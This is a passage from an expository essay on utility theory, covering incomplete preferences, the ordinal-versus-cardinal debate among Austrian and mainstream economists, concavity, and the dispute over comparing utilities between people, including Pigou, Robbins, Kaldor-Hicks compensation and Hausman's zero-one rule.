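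Economists usually respond by making her choose and treating the choice as her preference. Mandler answers that such choices often depend on what a person already has. If the colleague refuses to swap options she cannot compare, she will keep whichever she starts with, the hour or the £20. Her choices look inconsistent, but refusing to swap protects her from losing money. If she had already given up the hour for £22 and was willing to swap options she could not rank, she might trade the £22 for the hour and then give it up again for £20, leaving her £2 worse off.

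People typically demand more to give something up than they would pay to acquire it. Economists often explain this by loss aversion, the idea that losses hurt more than equal gains please. In Mandler's account, the gap arises without this asymmetry. The gap alone does not show which explanation is right, and Mandler recognises that some people with complete preferences also have a band of values. For example, someone may value a good much less once she has enough of it to feel safe, which puts a kink in her indifference curve at that point. But he argues that if sizeable kinks occur at every combination of goods, under mild conditions her preferences must be incomplete. Repeated small improvements test for incompleteness more directly, because they can show whether she cannot rank two particular options.

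A cost-benefit test, which compares what a policy is worth to people with what it costs, adds together the bands of everyone affected. Suppose 1,000 residents share a wetland, and each would pay at most £10 for an extra hectare but would need at least £40 to accept losing one. Together they value a gain at £10,000 and a loss at £40,000. If a hectare costs £25,000 to maintain, adding one fails the test because it costs more than the residents would pay, and removing one fails because it saves less than they would need. The present size therefore passes, as does any other size at which the cost lies between the residents' combined values for a gain and a loss. Mandler finds that economists often avoid this result by using the lowest values people report. Here, they would value the lost hectare at £10,000 and recommend removing it to save £25,000, although the residents would need £40,000 to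 accept the loss.

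## The charge that marginal questions are forced into a cardinal frame

If a person cannot rank her options, recording her answer as an equality of utilities is a mistake. Some economists object to a further step even when she can rank them. A question about the margin asks her only to rank two options, they say, but theorists then treat her answer as if it were about the sizes of utilities. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

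1. A choice at the margin requires only a ranking of two options, or an indifference between them.
2. Every increasing transformation of a person's utilities preserves her rankings and indifferences.
3. Increasing transformations do not preserve comparisons of utility differences.
4. Restating a marginal choice as a utility-difference comparison therefore adds something that the choice does not support.

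The second premise is true by definition. It also applies to marginal rates of substitution, because the factor that a transformation introduces cancels out of the ratio.

An exchange about ice cream shows that the third is too strong. In Mises Wire's *Why Austrians Stress Ordinal Utility*, the economist Robert Murphy imagines John, who would pick vanilla over chocolate and chocolate over pistachio. Murphy thinks it is nonsense to ask which of these two preferences is bigger. Friedman had asked him by email whether John must at least prefer vanilla to pistachio by more than he prefers vanilla to chocolate. Murphy called this an excellent objection that he had never considered, but replied, "Greater in what sense?" and asked what the underlying magnitude was.

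The containment rule provides an answer. Every set of numbers that fits John's ranking puts a wider gap between vanilla and pistachio than between vanilla and chocolate, because the first gap contains the second. Murphy can accept this comparison without giving up ordinalism, because it requires only the ranking. But he has to accept Baccelli's point that a ranking settles some comparisons of utility differences.

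The third premise holds for gaps that are adjacent or partly overlap, and the conclusion should be limited to those gaps too. In the employee's case, only the restatement that compares losing the hour unpaid with getting a £20 bonus adds anything to her answer.

### From Hicks to the Austrian school

Hicks wanted the theory of demand to use only the indifference map, but he did not think economists would lose the older applications of utility. Edgeworth had defended measurable utility by arguing that theories of public finance and industrial conciliation depended on it. In Hicks and Allen's article, Hicks replied that economists could build more general theories without it and then recover the traditional ones by adding "a particular ethical postulate". On this view, economists may make a cardinal assumption if they state it openly.

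Members of the Austrian school, which began with Menger in Vienna, have taken the charge much further. Rothbard (1956), in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, held that economists may rely only on preferences that people demonstrate by acting on them. He agreed with Hicks and Allen that utility is ordinal, but he thought they had replaced a sound concept, marginal utility, with an unsound one, indifference.

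According to Rothbard, marginal utility implies measurement only if economists treat it as a derivative, a rate of change over infinitely small steps. People act on whole eggs or whole cartons, so he ranked those. On his scale for a man who wants eggs, five eggs rank above four, four above three, and so on down to one egg, followed by the second egg, the third, the fourth and the fifth. This ranking gave Rothbard a law of diminishing marginal utility without total utility.

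Econlib's *Murray Rothbard in the Financial Times* turns the charge against Rothbard, arguing that a ranking cannot sensibly be divided into marginal pieces, so he must have been using cardinal utility without knowing it. That is right if the second egg ranks below the first because going from one egg to two adds less utility than going from none to one, since this compares two adjacent utility differences. A defender of Rothbard could say that the egg's owner is ranking uses. He might want one egg for breakfast and another for a cake, and choose breakfast if he had only one. Both uses improve on having no egg, so his choice shows which improvement is larger. But it does not show that using a second egg for the cake adds less than using the first for breakfast, unless the value of each use is independent of the other.

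Rothbard rejected indifference because he held that every action reveals a preference. A hungry man with two equally attractive meals tosses a coin rather than starve, and Rothbard thought the toss itself established a preference. Caplan (1999), in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, replies that people know by introspection that they are sometimes indifferent, for example between a green sweater and a blue one. He thinks the Austrians cannot consistently dismiss this knowledge, since they reject behaviourism in the social sciences. He also cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that Rothbard himself relied on indifference when he called the units of a good interchangeable. Gene Callahan answered in Mises Daily that Rothbard and Ludwig von Mises considered indifference irrelevant to economics, not nonsensical.

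The marginal rate of substitution does not depend on who is right about this. The employee prefers to refuse £19 and to accept £21, and she can act on both preferences. Offers a penny apart would establish her rate to within about a penny, even if none left her exactly indifferent.

### Numbers on the curves

Barnett (2003), in *The Modern Theory of Consumer Behavior*, makes the fullest case that indifference-curve analysis is itself cardinal. He argues that economists assign real numbers to bundles and then differentiate the resulting function, which they could not do with ranks such as "first", "second" and "third". Block and Wutscher (2014), in *Ordinal or Cardinal Utility*, make a similar argument. They accept that an economist could relabel three indifference curves from 5, 6 and 7 to 50, 60 and 70 without changing anything. But at the consumer's best purchase, the ratio of two marginal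 utilities must equal the ratio of two prices, and they argue that dividing one rank by another, such as the 100th by the 50th, is meaningless. They conclude that economists have to give up either ordinal utility or indifference curves.

Caplan's reply to this kind of charge is that utility numbers only label a ranking. When an economist assigns a utility of 8 to one bundle and 7 to another, she means only that the person prefers the first. This explains the labels, but not why we can divide one marginal utility by another. We can do so because only the utilities of whole bundles can be relabeled, and relabeling them multiplies both marginal utilities at a bundle by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Relabeling can turn 20/15 into 40/30, but never into 18/15. Block and Wutscher suppose that if marginal utilities were ordinal, 20/15 would be equivalent to 18/15, though the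 two cannot both equal the same price ratio. They treat each marginal utility as a label that we could change by itself.

Barnett grants that the marginal rate of substitution is the same on every permitted scale, but objects that it is still a cardinal number. The rate is cardinal, but it measures goods rather than utility. His own calculation divides utils (units of utility) per bushel of wheat by utils per bushel of corn, so the utils cancel and leave bushels of corn per bushel of wheat.

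Ordinal theory allows many quantities of this kind. Hicks and Allen used the elasticity of substitution to measure how rapidly a person's rate of substitution changes as she moves along an indifference curve. This elasticity is the relative change in the proportion of the two goods divided by the relative change in the rate. For the woman with apples and pears, the rate in pears per apple always equals the number of pears she has for each apple. Their relative changes are therefore equal, so the elasticity is 1 whether we write her utility as xy, ln(xy) or −1/(xy).

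Barnett's objection is stronger when economists instead write the condition for the best purchase as an equality between the marginal utility per dollar spent on each good. Each of those amounts depends on the utility scale, although their equality does not.

He also gives an example of this kind of error. Bundle A contains 100 units of each of two goods, and B contains 121 of the first and 100 of the second. C contains 400 of each, and D contains 420.25 of the first and 400 of the second. If utility is 2√(xy), the four bundles have utilities of 200, 220, 800 and 820. The difference is 20 in both pairs, so the person seems to prefer B to A exactly as much as she prefers D to C.

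Barnett rightly rejects that inference, but the only other scale he tries is a positive affine transformation of the first, which always keeps equal differences equal. The gap between C and D becomes almost four times the gap between A and B if we square the utilities instead, and about a quarter of it if we take logarithms. Economists who use indifference curves have no grounds for calling the two differences equal, and none of their conclusions about demand requires them to.

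Another of Barnett's arguments concerns the formula 10x^0.25 y^0.25, which gives a utility of 80 to a bundle with 16 units of one good and 256 of the other. We can place this bundle between two others with utilities of 79.93 and 80.07 without knowing what those two contain. Barnett thinks a true ranking would require us to know. But the formula encodes a ranking of every possible bundle, so whoever adopted it had already made the comparisons.

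Some of the Austrian complaints have little to do with cardinality. Barnett points out that under a formula like this, a person would rather have one house and one pencil than a million houses and no pencil. The formula does describe people's preferences poorly, but the fault is in how it ranks the bundles, which is an ordinal matter. He and Rothbard also object that people do not choose between infinitely small quantities. Caplan replies that Rothbard would then have to give up the intersecting supply and demand curves in his own books. With whole units and whole cents, buyers might want one unit more than sellers offer at $1.00 and two fewer at $1.01, so no price would balance the market. In any case, the containment rule uses no calculus and applies to whole eggs.

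### Why sizes might matter

Some people resist the first premise, that a marginal choice requires only a ranking, because they think rankings leave out too much. Friedman proposes a test for Murphy's example. We find the smallest bribe for which John will eat chocolate instead of vanilla, and the smallest for which he will eat pistachio instead of chocolate. If the first bribe is larger, that is evidence that he prefers vanilla to chocolate by more than he prefers chocolate to pistachio. Friedman says there could be no such evidence if the comparison were meaningless.

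The bribes, like Jones's payments for replacing his goods, are a guide only if separability holds. Friedman recognises this and presents the result as evidence rather than proof. The assumption seems safe for ice cream, though.

Rothbard came close to the same idea. Robbins had said that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings, and had not explained how an ordinalist could allow this comparison. Rothbard imagined someone who would pay $10,000 for the Rembrandt, $8,000 for the Holbein and $20 for the Munnings. He placed the paintings and various sums of money in one ranking, and saw no need to measure anything. The ranking is ordinal, but if every dollar matters equally to the buyer, it also implies Robbins's comparison, because the first price difference, $2,000, is smaller than the second, $7,980.

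Murphy warns against reading too much into such scales. He imagines someone who always prefers the collection of bills and coins with the higher total value. We could model her choices by assigning 1 util to a penny and 2,000 to a $20 bill, but he denies that this would prove that cardinal utility exists. He is right that we cannot tell from her choices alone how strongly she feels about a penny or a $20 bill.

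Friedman also appeals to introspection. His preference for one ice cream over another feels much weaker than his preference that his house not burn down. In Ng's harsher example, someone with purely ordinal preferences could say that she prefers her present situation to an ant bite, and an ant bite to being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid, but not which preference was stronger. Yet hardly anyone would have trouble comparing these two adjacent gaps.

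Murphy's own friendship analogy also supports the view that people can compare differences without using percentages. He thinks we can rank our friends but cannot sensibly call one friendship 38 per cent larger than another. Yet people do say that they are far closer to their best friend than to the next, and about equally close to the next two.

These examples make it hard to believe that cardinal comparisons are meaningless, but they do not show that marginal choices involve such comparisons. A person who dreads acid far more than ants knows this from imagining both, not from her ranking of them.

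Options with several features pose a more direct challenge to the first premise. The psychologists Kemp and Grace, in *Can Ordinal Utility Exist?*, describe a choice between Andrew's restaurant, which is cheaper, and Brian's, which has better food. Someone who has only separate rankings of restaurants by price and by food cannot work out from them which one she prefers. If the rankings are unrelated, they settle only half of all pairs, the ones in which the same restaurant is better in both respects. With more features, the rankings generally settle fewer pairs.

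Scoring the features separately does not help unless the sizes of the scores mean something. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a flat scores 1 for its size, 2 for its central location and −1 for its cost, a total of 2. Suppose a larger and cheaper flat on the outskirts scores 2 for size, −2 for location and 0 for cost. Its total is 0, so the central flat ranks higher. If the location scores are instead ½ for the centre and 0 for the outskirts, the ranking on each feature stays the same, but the central flat totals ½ and the larger flat totals 2.

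People can have an ordinal utility without an interval scale more often than Kemp and Grace infer. A diner can compare whole restaurants, giving up some quality for a lower price, without having a score for either feature. She needs to know how much of one she would exchange for the other, which is what an indifference map records. If the features interact, she may have a complete ranking but no additive scale.

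Their evidence about how people rank things is suggestive but limited. With a colleague, they asked 26 people to rank 20 artistic photographs, viewing only one at a time. Sixteen began by using grades or categories. In a second experiment, they asked 40 people simply to assess the photographs. Thirty gave marks out of 10 or 20, and only two produced a ranking. So people readily use numbers, but this does not establish that a rise from 11 to 12 marks means as much to them as a rise from 17 to 18.

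The first premise is true of someone who has already ranked the complete options, but not of anyone who has to build that ranking out of separate judgements, because she needs to know how much each judgement counts.

### Between ordinal and cardinal

Rothbard insisted that there was "no room for an intermediate case" between full measurement and mere ranking. He thought measurement required an objective unit for something that extends in space. He rejected temperature as an example of a weaker kind of scale because, he argued, Celsius and Fahrenheit both derive from a scale with an absolute zero. But people were comparing rises in temperature long before physicists established an absolute zero.

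Mandler (2006), in *Cardinality versus Ordinality*, identifies further possibilities between ordinal and cardinal utility. He starts with sets of utility functions. We can think of such a set as all the functions we would accept as descriptions of a person, each of which represents her ranking. A comparison of utility differences is settled if every function in the set gives the same result. Ordinal utility admits every function that represents the ranking, whereas cardinal utility admits only one function and its positive affine transformations. A smaller set settles more comparisons but takes more measurement to justify.

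Mandler uses this idea to order assumptions about utility by how much measurement they require. He is most interested in concavity. A utility function is concave if the utility of the average of any two bundles is at least the average of their utilities. For money, this means that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. The functions x, √x and x² all rank sums of money the same way, but only the first two are concave.

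| Utility functions we admit | First £40 against the next £40 | First £40 against the next £60 |
|---|---|---|
| Every increasing function | not settled | not settled |
| Every increasing concave function | the first adds at least as much | not settled |
| √x and its positive affine transformations | the first adds more | the first adds more |

Concave functions give different answers in the last column. The next £60 adds more utility than the first £40 under x, but less under √x, where the first £40 adds 6.3 and the next £60 adds 3.7. So concavity settles more comparisons than a ranking does, but fewer than a cardinal scale. We also cannot describe concavity by a list of permitted transformations, as the usual test of meaningfulness requires, because squaring √x gives x, which is concave, while squaring x gives x², which is not. This is a good reason to start from sets of functions instead.

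Concavity also explains the shape of indifference curves. If two bundles are equally good and utility is concave, any mixture of them must be at least as good as either, so the curves cannot bow away from the origin. Concavity is therefore a stronger condition than the one the consumer of butter and margarine met, which was diminishing marginal utility for each good separately. Mandler sees concavity as a compromise between the old cardinal theory and the ordinal one. He contrasts it with an explanation by Kenneth Arrow and Tjalling Koopmans, which relies on people's freedom to choose when to consume. Mandler finds that the utility functions in this supposedly ordinal theory belong to the cardinal class.

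It is hard to justify excluding utility functions that are not concave. Choices between sums of money cannot exclude x², for example. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) reports that economists do not usually consider concavity a good assumption, mainly because it is hard to interpret economically. The paper offers axioms for concavity within Alt's theory, in which people rank changes as well as options. The charge therefore applies to concavity too, because concavity adds something to the ranking of options. But it adds less than a full cardinal scale would, because a person might be confident that each extra pound matters no more to her than the last with no idea how quickly its value falls.

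Mandler argues that the same compromise can support the core policies of utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the sum of people's utilities. Redistribution, for example, might require little measurement. Suppose the utility of money is concave for both Ana and Ben, and we ask two yes-or-no questions. Would raising Ana's income from £19,000 to £20,000 add at least as much utility as cutting Ben's from £41,000 to £40,000 would take away? Would the answer be the same if they swapped incomes?

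Suppose both answers are yes, and that Ana has £8,000 and Ben has £60,000. Moving £10,000 from Ben to Ana leaves her with £18,000 and him with £50,000. By concavity, each £1,000 she receives raises her utility by at least as much as the step from £19,000 to £20,000 would. Each £1,000 he gives up lowers his utility by no more than the step from £41,000 to £40,000 would. The transfer therefore cannot lower total utility, whichever concave functions describe them. If Ben is the poorer one, the second answer justifies the same transfer from Ana to him.

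Nobody has assigned a number to Ana's or Ben's utility, but the method gives no verdict in some cases. If Ana has £25,000 and Ben has £35,000, some admissible functions count for a transfer and others count against it. Both answers are also comparisons of utility units between people, which cannot be derived from Ana's ranking or Ben's.

The charge is sound when someone interprets a marginal choice as a comparison of separate or overlapping utility differences but cannot say why the utility functions that would reverse that comparison should be excluded. It does not apply to indifference curves, which involve no such comparison. It also does not rule out cardinal comparisons in general, because their absence from a ranking is no evidence that a person has nothing more to report.

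## The dispute over comparing different people's utilities

An extra £100 seems to matter more to a poor person than to a rich one. Many English economists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries concluded that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, and Edgeworth and others built theories of taxation on this argument. The argument requires comparing one person's units of utility with another's, which is not possible from each person's ranking or cardinal utility alone.

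### The case for transfers

The Cambridge economist Pigou argues in *The Economics of Welfare* that a transfer from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" must increase total satisfaction, because it satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. He infers that anything that raises the real income of the poor will generally increase economic welfare, provided it does not shrink the national income.

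Suppose Ana has an income of £16,000 and Ben has £64,000, and each person's utility is the square root of their income in thousands of pounds. If £9,000 moves from Ben to Ana, her utility rises from 4 to 5 and his falls from 8 to about 7.42. She gains 1 and he loses 0.58, so the total rises. The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Curves: each person's marginal utility of income falls as their income rises.
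- Units: the two scales have a common unit, so we can subtract Ben's loss from Ana's gain.
- Similarity: in that unit, Ana and Ben have the same marginal utility at the same income.
- Output: the transfer does not reduce the total income they share.

Choices between jobs or gambles might support the assumption about curves, because they can give each person a cardinal utility. But they cannot supply a common unit, because we can still rescale each person's utilities separately. If we double every number on Ben's scale, his loss becomes 1.17, which exceeds Ana's gain, so the transfer lowers the total. Any multiplier above about 1.71 has the same effect.

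Jevons had seen the problem. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling (quoted in Levy and Peart 2016, *The Inscrutability of the Mind*). Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, doubted whether different people's happiness could be added: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

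Pigou deals with the problem by assumption when he specifies people "of similar temperament". He concedes that transfers might not raise welfare if the rich were inherently capable of more satisfaction from any given income. He also considers the claims that their upbringing has given them this greater capacity, and that poor people would waste a sudden increase. He answers that if the higher income lasts, and especially if a new generation grows up with it, education and habit will develop the capacity to enjoy it. This is a plausible account of how tastes would change, but it doesn't show that poor people's capacity for satisfaction would end up equal to that of the rich, because comparing the two capacities also requires a common unit.

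Even if everyone has the same utility function, the argument supports transfers from richer to poorer people, not every reduction in inequality. Pigou notes that the two can differ when there are more than two people. If utility is the square root of income in thousands of pounds, incomes of £4,000, £4,000 and £22,000 give a total utility of 8.7, while incomes of nothing, £15,000 and £15,000 give only 7.7. Yet the second set of incomes is less unequal when measured by the mean square deviation from the average, a measure Pigou discusses.

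### No evidence, or a value judgement?

Robbins (1932) found the case for transfers specious. In his view, diminishing marginal utility describes only how one person ranks the uses of a good. In the theory of exchange, economists can compare the importance to a buyer of a sixpenny loaf with that of other things he could buy for sixpence. They can also compare his order of preferences with the baker's. But they never have to compare the satisfaction he gets from the bread with the satisfaction the baker gets from the sixpence.

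Robbins makes two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that no evidence could settle a comparison of different people's satisfaction. If two observers disagree about which of two goods Ana prefers, they can ask her or watch what she chooses. But if they disagree about how her satisfaction from £1,000 compares with Ben's from £2,000, asking would not help, because Ana and Ben might each claim to get more satisfaction at the margin. A blood test would not measure their satisfaction, and neither of them can measure by introspection what is going on in the other's mind.

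Robbins also claims that comparing different people's satisfactions is "essentially normative". Western democracies, he says, agree for purposes of public finance to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Someone from another civilisation might reply that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Robbins thinks we might call this hateful, but that we could not prove it false or prove our own assumption true.

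Even if comparisons of different people's utilities cannot be tested, it does not follow that they are value judgements. Nobody will ever find out whether the first person to eat an oyster enjoyed it, but saying that she did is not a value judgement. The value judgement is the decision to treat people as equals when there is not enough evidence to compare them. A legislature can do this without believing that everyone has the same capacity for satisfaction. Robbins separately argues that even proof that a policy increases total satisfaction would not show that governments ought to adopt it.

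Robbins firmly believed that modern societies which do not treat people as equally capable of satisfaction are unstable, and objected only to presenting equal capacity as a scientific finding. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) calls the practical implications of the disagreement "very slender". According to Mises Wire, he did not dismiss the comparisons as meaningless there, although people have credited him with that view. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* reports that most economists took from him the belief that every mind is totally inscrutable to others.

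That belief sets a very high standard of evidence. If Ben has a broken leg and Ana has a mosquito bite, his screams and her shrug are good evidence that he is in more pain, because the two people have similar nervous systems and similar causes usually have similar effects. They would behave the same way if all her feelings were a thousand times stronger than his, but so large a difference would need an explanation. The philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that people understand one another by simulating other minds with their own. Rossi (2014), in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, argues that under certain conditions such simulation may provide a scientifically acceptable way to compare utilities. It is probably more reliable the more alike the two minds are.

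Even the best evidence of this kind fits more than one way of comparing utilities. *Are interpersonal comparisons of utility indeterminate?* draws a parallel with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that incompatible translations of a language can fit everything its speakers say and do. The paper proposes two non-arbitrary ways of choosing among the comparisons. We can give certain states of affairs a special moral significance, or assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable. Pigou's assumption of similar temperament could be defended on either ground, as a commitment to equal treatment or as a fixed connection between utility and income. Either way, an economist who makes the assumption adds something to the data, and this part of Robbins's case seems right.

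### Could the winners pay the losers?

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, agreed with Robbins about comparing different people's utilities but still wanted economists to be able to give advice. He likened measuring social satisfaction to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that work on different principles. Anyone who combined the readings would have to weight each one, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones.

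Some improvements can be identified without weighing one person's utility against another's. Suppose Ana would give up half a pear for an apple, while Ben would give up two pears for one. If she gives him a little of her apple for the same amount of pear, both are better off. Such trades are possible until their marginal rates of substitution are equal. Hicks makes equal rates one condition of an optimum, a state in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. The condition compares people only by these rates, which depend only on ordinal preferences. It cannot select a single optimum, because there are indefinitely many, each with a different distribution of wealth.

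Most reforms make somebody worse off. For example, Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports, helped people who bought bread and harmed landlords. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts that Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense, an assumption Robbins thought unwarranted. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists did not need to compare utilities. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that Kaldor asked instead whether the people who gain from a reform could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Kaldor said that whether the landlords should actually receive any money was a political question. Hicks adopted the same test.

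In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass this test. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses an example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Two people, here called Ana and Ben, would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

| | Before the project | After the project |
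|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Ana | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

The project passes the test because Ana could give Ben one unit of cotton afterwards and still have as much as she had before. Ben would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to his original two units of wheat. But cancelling the project also passes. Ben would get his second unit of wheat back and could give it to Ana. She would then have one unit of each good, which she prefers to two units of cotton, and he would have one unit of wheat, as he did under the project.

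Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Samuelson thought the result should not depend on how goods happen to be distributed in either state. He wanted economists to use a test that is much harder to pass, which compares all the combinations of utilities that redistribution could produce in one state with all those it could produce in the other.

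Just and colleagues argue that reversals are rarely a problem in practice. Both states in Coleman's example are wasteful, because the land could grow either crop, and no reversal can occur if the winners actually pay. They also claimed that when production possibilities stay the same, reversals require inferior goods, but Just, Schmitz and Zerbe published an erratum on that claim in *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*.

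Adding up the amounts that people would pay or accept also has a problem. Feldman describes an example by Robin Boadway in which a fixed stock of goods moves from one efficient distribution to another. The winner's gain, measured in money, exceeds the loser's loss, yet the winner cannot compensate the loser and still come out ahead.

Even if the test always gave consistent results, a hypothetical payment would compensate nobody. If Ben pays Ana for her loss, the reform harms neither of them, and nobody has to compare their utilities. If he doesn't, the reform leaves her worse off. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) point out that Pareto, whom some credit with an early version of the test, argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if people actually receive it.

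Hicks admitted that progress without compensation had created "a roll of victims". He urged economists to consider each reform together with a practical compensation scheme, and to take into account any harm the scheme would do to production. But he did not think they should always recommend compensation, because he regarded whether to compensate as a question of distribution on which no generally acceptable principle exists.

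When compensation isn't actually paid, the test tends to favour the rich. Suppose a reform is worth £1,100 to Ben and costs Ana £1,000. It passes, because he could pay her £1,000 and keep £100. But if he doesn't pay, then with the incomes and square-root utilities from the case for transfers, his utility rises by 0.07 and hers falls by 0.13. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, makes the same objection to using money as a proxy for utility, since rich people tend to get less utility from each extra pound.

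A follower of Robbins would reject this calculation because it compares Ana's utility with Ben's. But he cannot then say that the reform increases welfare, because saying that Ben's £1,100 outweighs Ana's £1,000 gives their pounds equal weight, and Hicks himself had said that equal weights were just one possible choice.

### Imagining life as someone else

The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi treated comparisons between people as a special kind of preference. Arrow, who is better known for a theorem about the difficulty of combining rankings without such comparisons, called them judgements of extended sympathy. Someone who makes one might rank being Ana at home, with all Ana's tastes, against being Ben by the sea, with all of his. If a function V represents these rankings, Ana is better off in situation x than Ben is in situation y exactly when

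V(Ana, x) > V(Ben, y).

This is a level comparison, so V can be ordinal. Harsanyi also considered gambles. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being any member of society. If only Ana and Ben are involved, the observer can compare an even chance of being either of them before a transfer with an even chance of being either of them after it. By the algebra of even-chance gambles, he prefers the transfer exactly when

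V(Ana, after) − V(Ana, before) > V(Ben, before) − V(Ben, after).

His preference between two gambles therefore becomes a unit comparison, although it may also reflect his attitude to risk.

It is hard to say whose preferences V represents. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who published an influential critique of utility comparisons in 1995, rejects the obvious candidates. Whether Ana is better off than Ben does not depend on what a bystander wants. A bystander might think Ana is better off but still prefer to be Ben because Ben is nobler. If the bystander prefers to be Ana because she is better off, that preference depends on the comparison and so cannot be the basis for it.

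Defenders of extended sympathy usually answer that the observer sets aside his own tastes and takes on first Ana's and then Ben's. They hope he can use psychological laws to do this. People's tastes have causes, so anyone with Ana's biology and upbringing would presumably have tastes like hers. Hausman replies that we could use such laws to work out which preferences a person's history produces, but not whether the world satisfies Ana's preferences more fully than Ben's.

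### Hausman and the zero-one rule

Hausman's main target is the theory that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. In this theory, a preference is satisfied when things are as the person prefers, whatever she feels about it. The philosopher Weintraub lays out Hausman's argument in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 reply with the same title as Hausman's paper. Hausman's first premise is that the only way to compare preferences is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's utility function a top value of 1 and a bottom value of 0. His other premises are that this rule is unfair and that no conception of well-being is tenable unless it permits ethically acceptable comparisons between people. He concludes that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences.

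Most of his paper defends the premise about the zero-one rule. If we know only Ana's and Ben's rankings, utility is only a position in a ranking, so to compare their levels we would have to know whether Ana is higher in her ranking than Ben is in his. Counting the options above and below them doesn't help, because the count depends on how finely we describe the options. If we split the option "a week by the sea" into "a week by the sea in a hotel" and "a week by the sea in a tent", we add a place to the ranking without making anyone better or worse off. If we include gambles, every option between the top and the bottom has infinitely many options both above and below it.

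Hausman argues that even if there were a correct way to count, the result would depend on how many possibilities each person could imagine, which has no moral importance. He concludes that ordinal utilities have at most three comparable positions: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between. Comparing units is no easier, because a ranking leaves many utility differences undetermined even for one person. If utility is only ordinal, the philosopher Robert Nozick's description of an imaginary "utility monster", who always gains more utility from resources than anyone else, has no clear meaning.

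Hausman therefore thinks Robbins was right to deny that ordinal utilities are comparable, but wrong to attribute this to our inability to observe one another's minds. In his view, calling the comparisons value judgements does not help either, because no commitment to fairness or equality can establish which of two intermediate positions is higher.

A cardinal utility helps only if it has an upper and a lower limit, since otherwise the distances above and below every option are infinite for everyone. If it has both, we can calculate how far up her own range a person is:

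n(x) = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)].

The number n is a ratio of utility differences, so it is the same on every permitted scale. The zero-one rule compares people by their values of n. Under this rule, if Ana is at 0.8 and Ben is at 0.6, Ana is better off, and a move from the bottom to the top of the scale counts equally for both.

Others had proposed this rule as a way of treating people fairly. Hausman argues that the preference theory requires it whether or not it is fair. If Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, their preferences are not satisfied at all, so neither can be worse off than the other.

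He also argues from changes in preference. Suppose Ana and Ben are both at the bottom but have different preferences, and hers then become identical to his while she stays at the bottom. Her welfare has not changed, since the world did not satisfy her preferences to any extent before and still does not. She and Ben now have the same preferences and the same position, so they are equally well off, and they must have been equally well off before the change. The same reasoning applies at the top.

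The limits of each person's scale come from everything she has conceived of, not just the options available to her. This has the strange result that her score can change while her life stays the same. Suppose Ana's life has a utility of 8 and the lives she has conceived of range from 0 to 10, so she scores 0.8. She then reads a novel that makes her conceive of a life worth 20, and her score falls to 0.4. If the novel had instead made her conceive of a life worth −10, her score would have risen to 0.9.

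Sen, the philosopher John Rawls and other critics had already found the rule's comparisons unacceptable. Hausman uses their objections against the preference theory. He says that people constantly compare how well off they are, but that there is little reason to think they are comparing how well the world satisfies their preferences.

A defender of the theory might count only informed and rational preferences, which could exclude Ana's fantasies. Hausman answers that the rule would still be implausible and ordinal comparisons still impossible. Economists sometimes say instead that preference satisfaction is only evidence of welfare. Hausman replies that it is too hard to measure to be good evidence, and that economists would still have to explain what welfare is.

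Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She also argues that his requirement that comparisons be ethically acceptable, if correct, could undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. This second objection is serious because someone who identifies welfare with pleasure, for example, has to compare Ana's pleasure with Ben's, and Jevons's worry that people may differ in susceptibility applies directly to feelings.

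One could also question Hausman's treatment of the top and bottom of people's rankings by distinguishing a proportion from an amount. Two full glasses are equally full, but one may hold more water. Hausman can answer that nothing in the preference theory corresponds to the water, because the theory defines welfare only by how far the world matches a person's ranking. Defending the objection would require adding something, such as the just-noticeable differences that Argenziano and Gilboa use as a common unit, which goes beyond the idea that only a person's position in her ranking matters.

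### When rough comparisons are enough

Some theorists measure well-being by more tangible things than preferences, such as health, education and income. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that somebody then has to combine these into a single index and justify using it for people with very different aims. This raises much the same questions as comparing utilities. But if one person does better than another on every item of a comprehensive list, we don't need an index to say who is better off.

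Pivato starts from cases such as one where Zara and her family and friends are comfortable, healthy and safe, while Juan and his family and friends are in a concentration camp or dying of haemorrhagic fever. It is hardly controversial that Zara is better off, on any theory of well-being. But if their circumstances were roughly equal, there might be no way to say who was better off.

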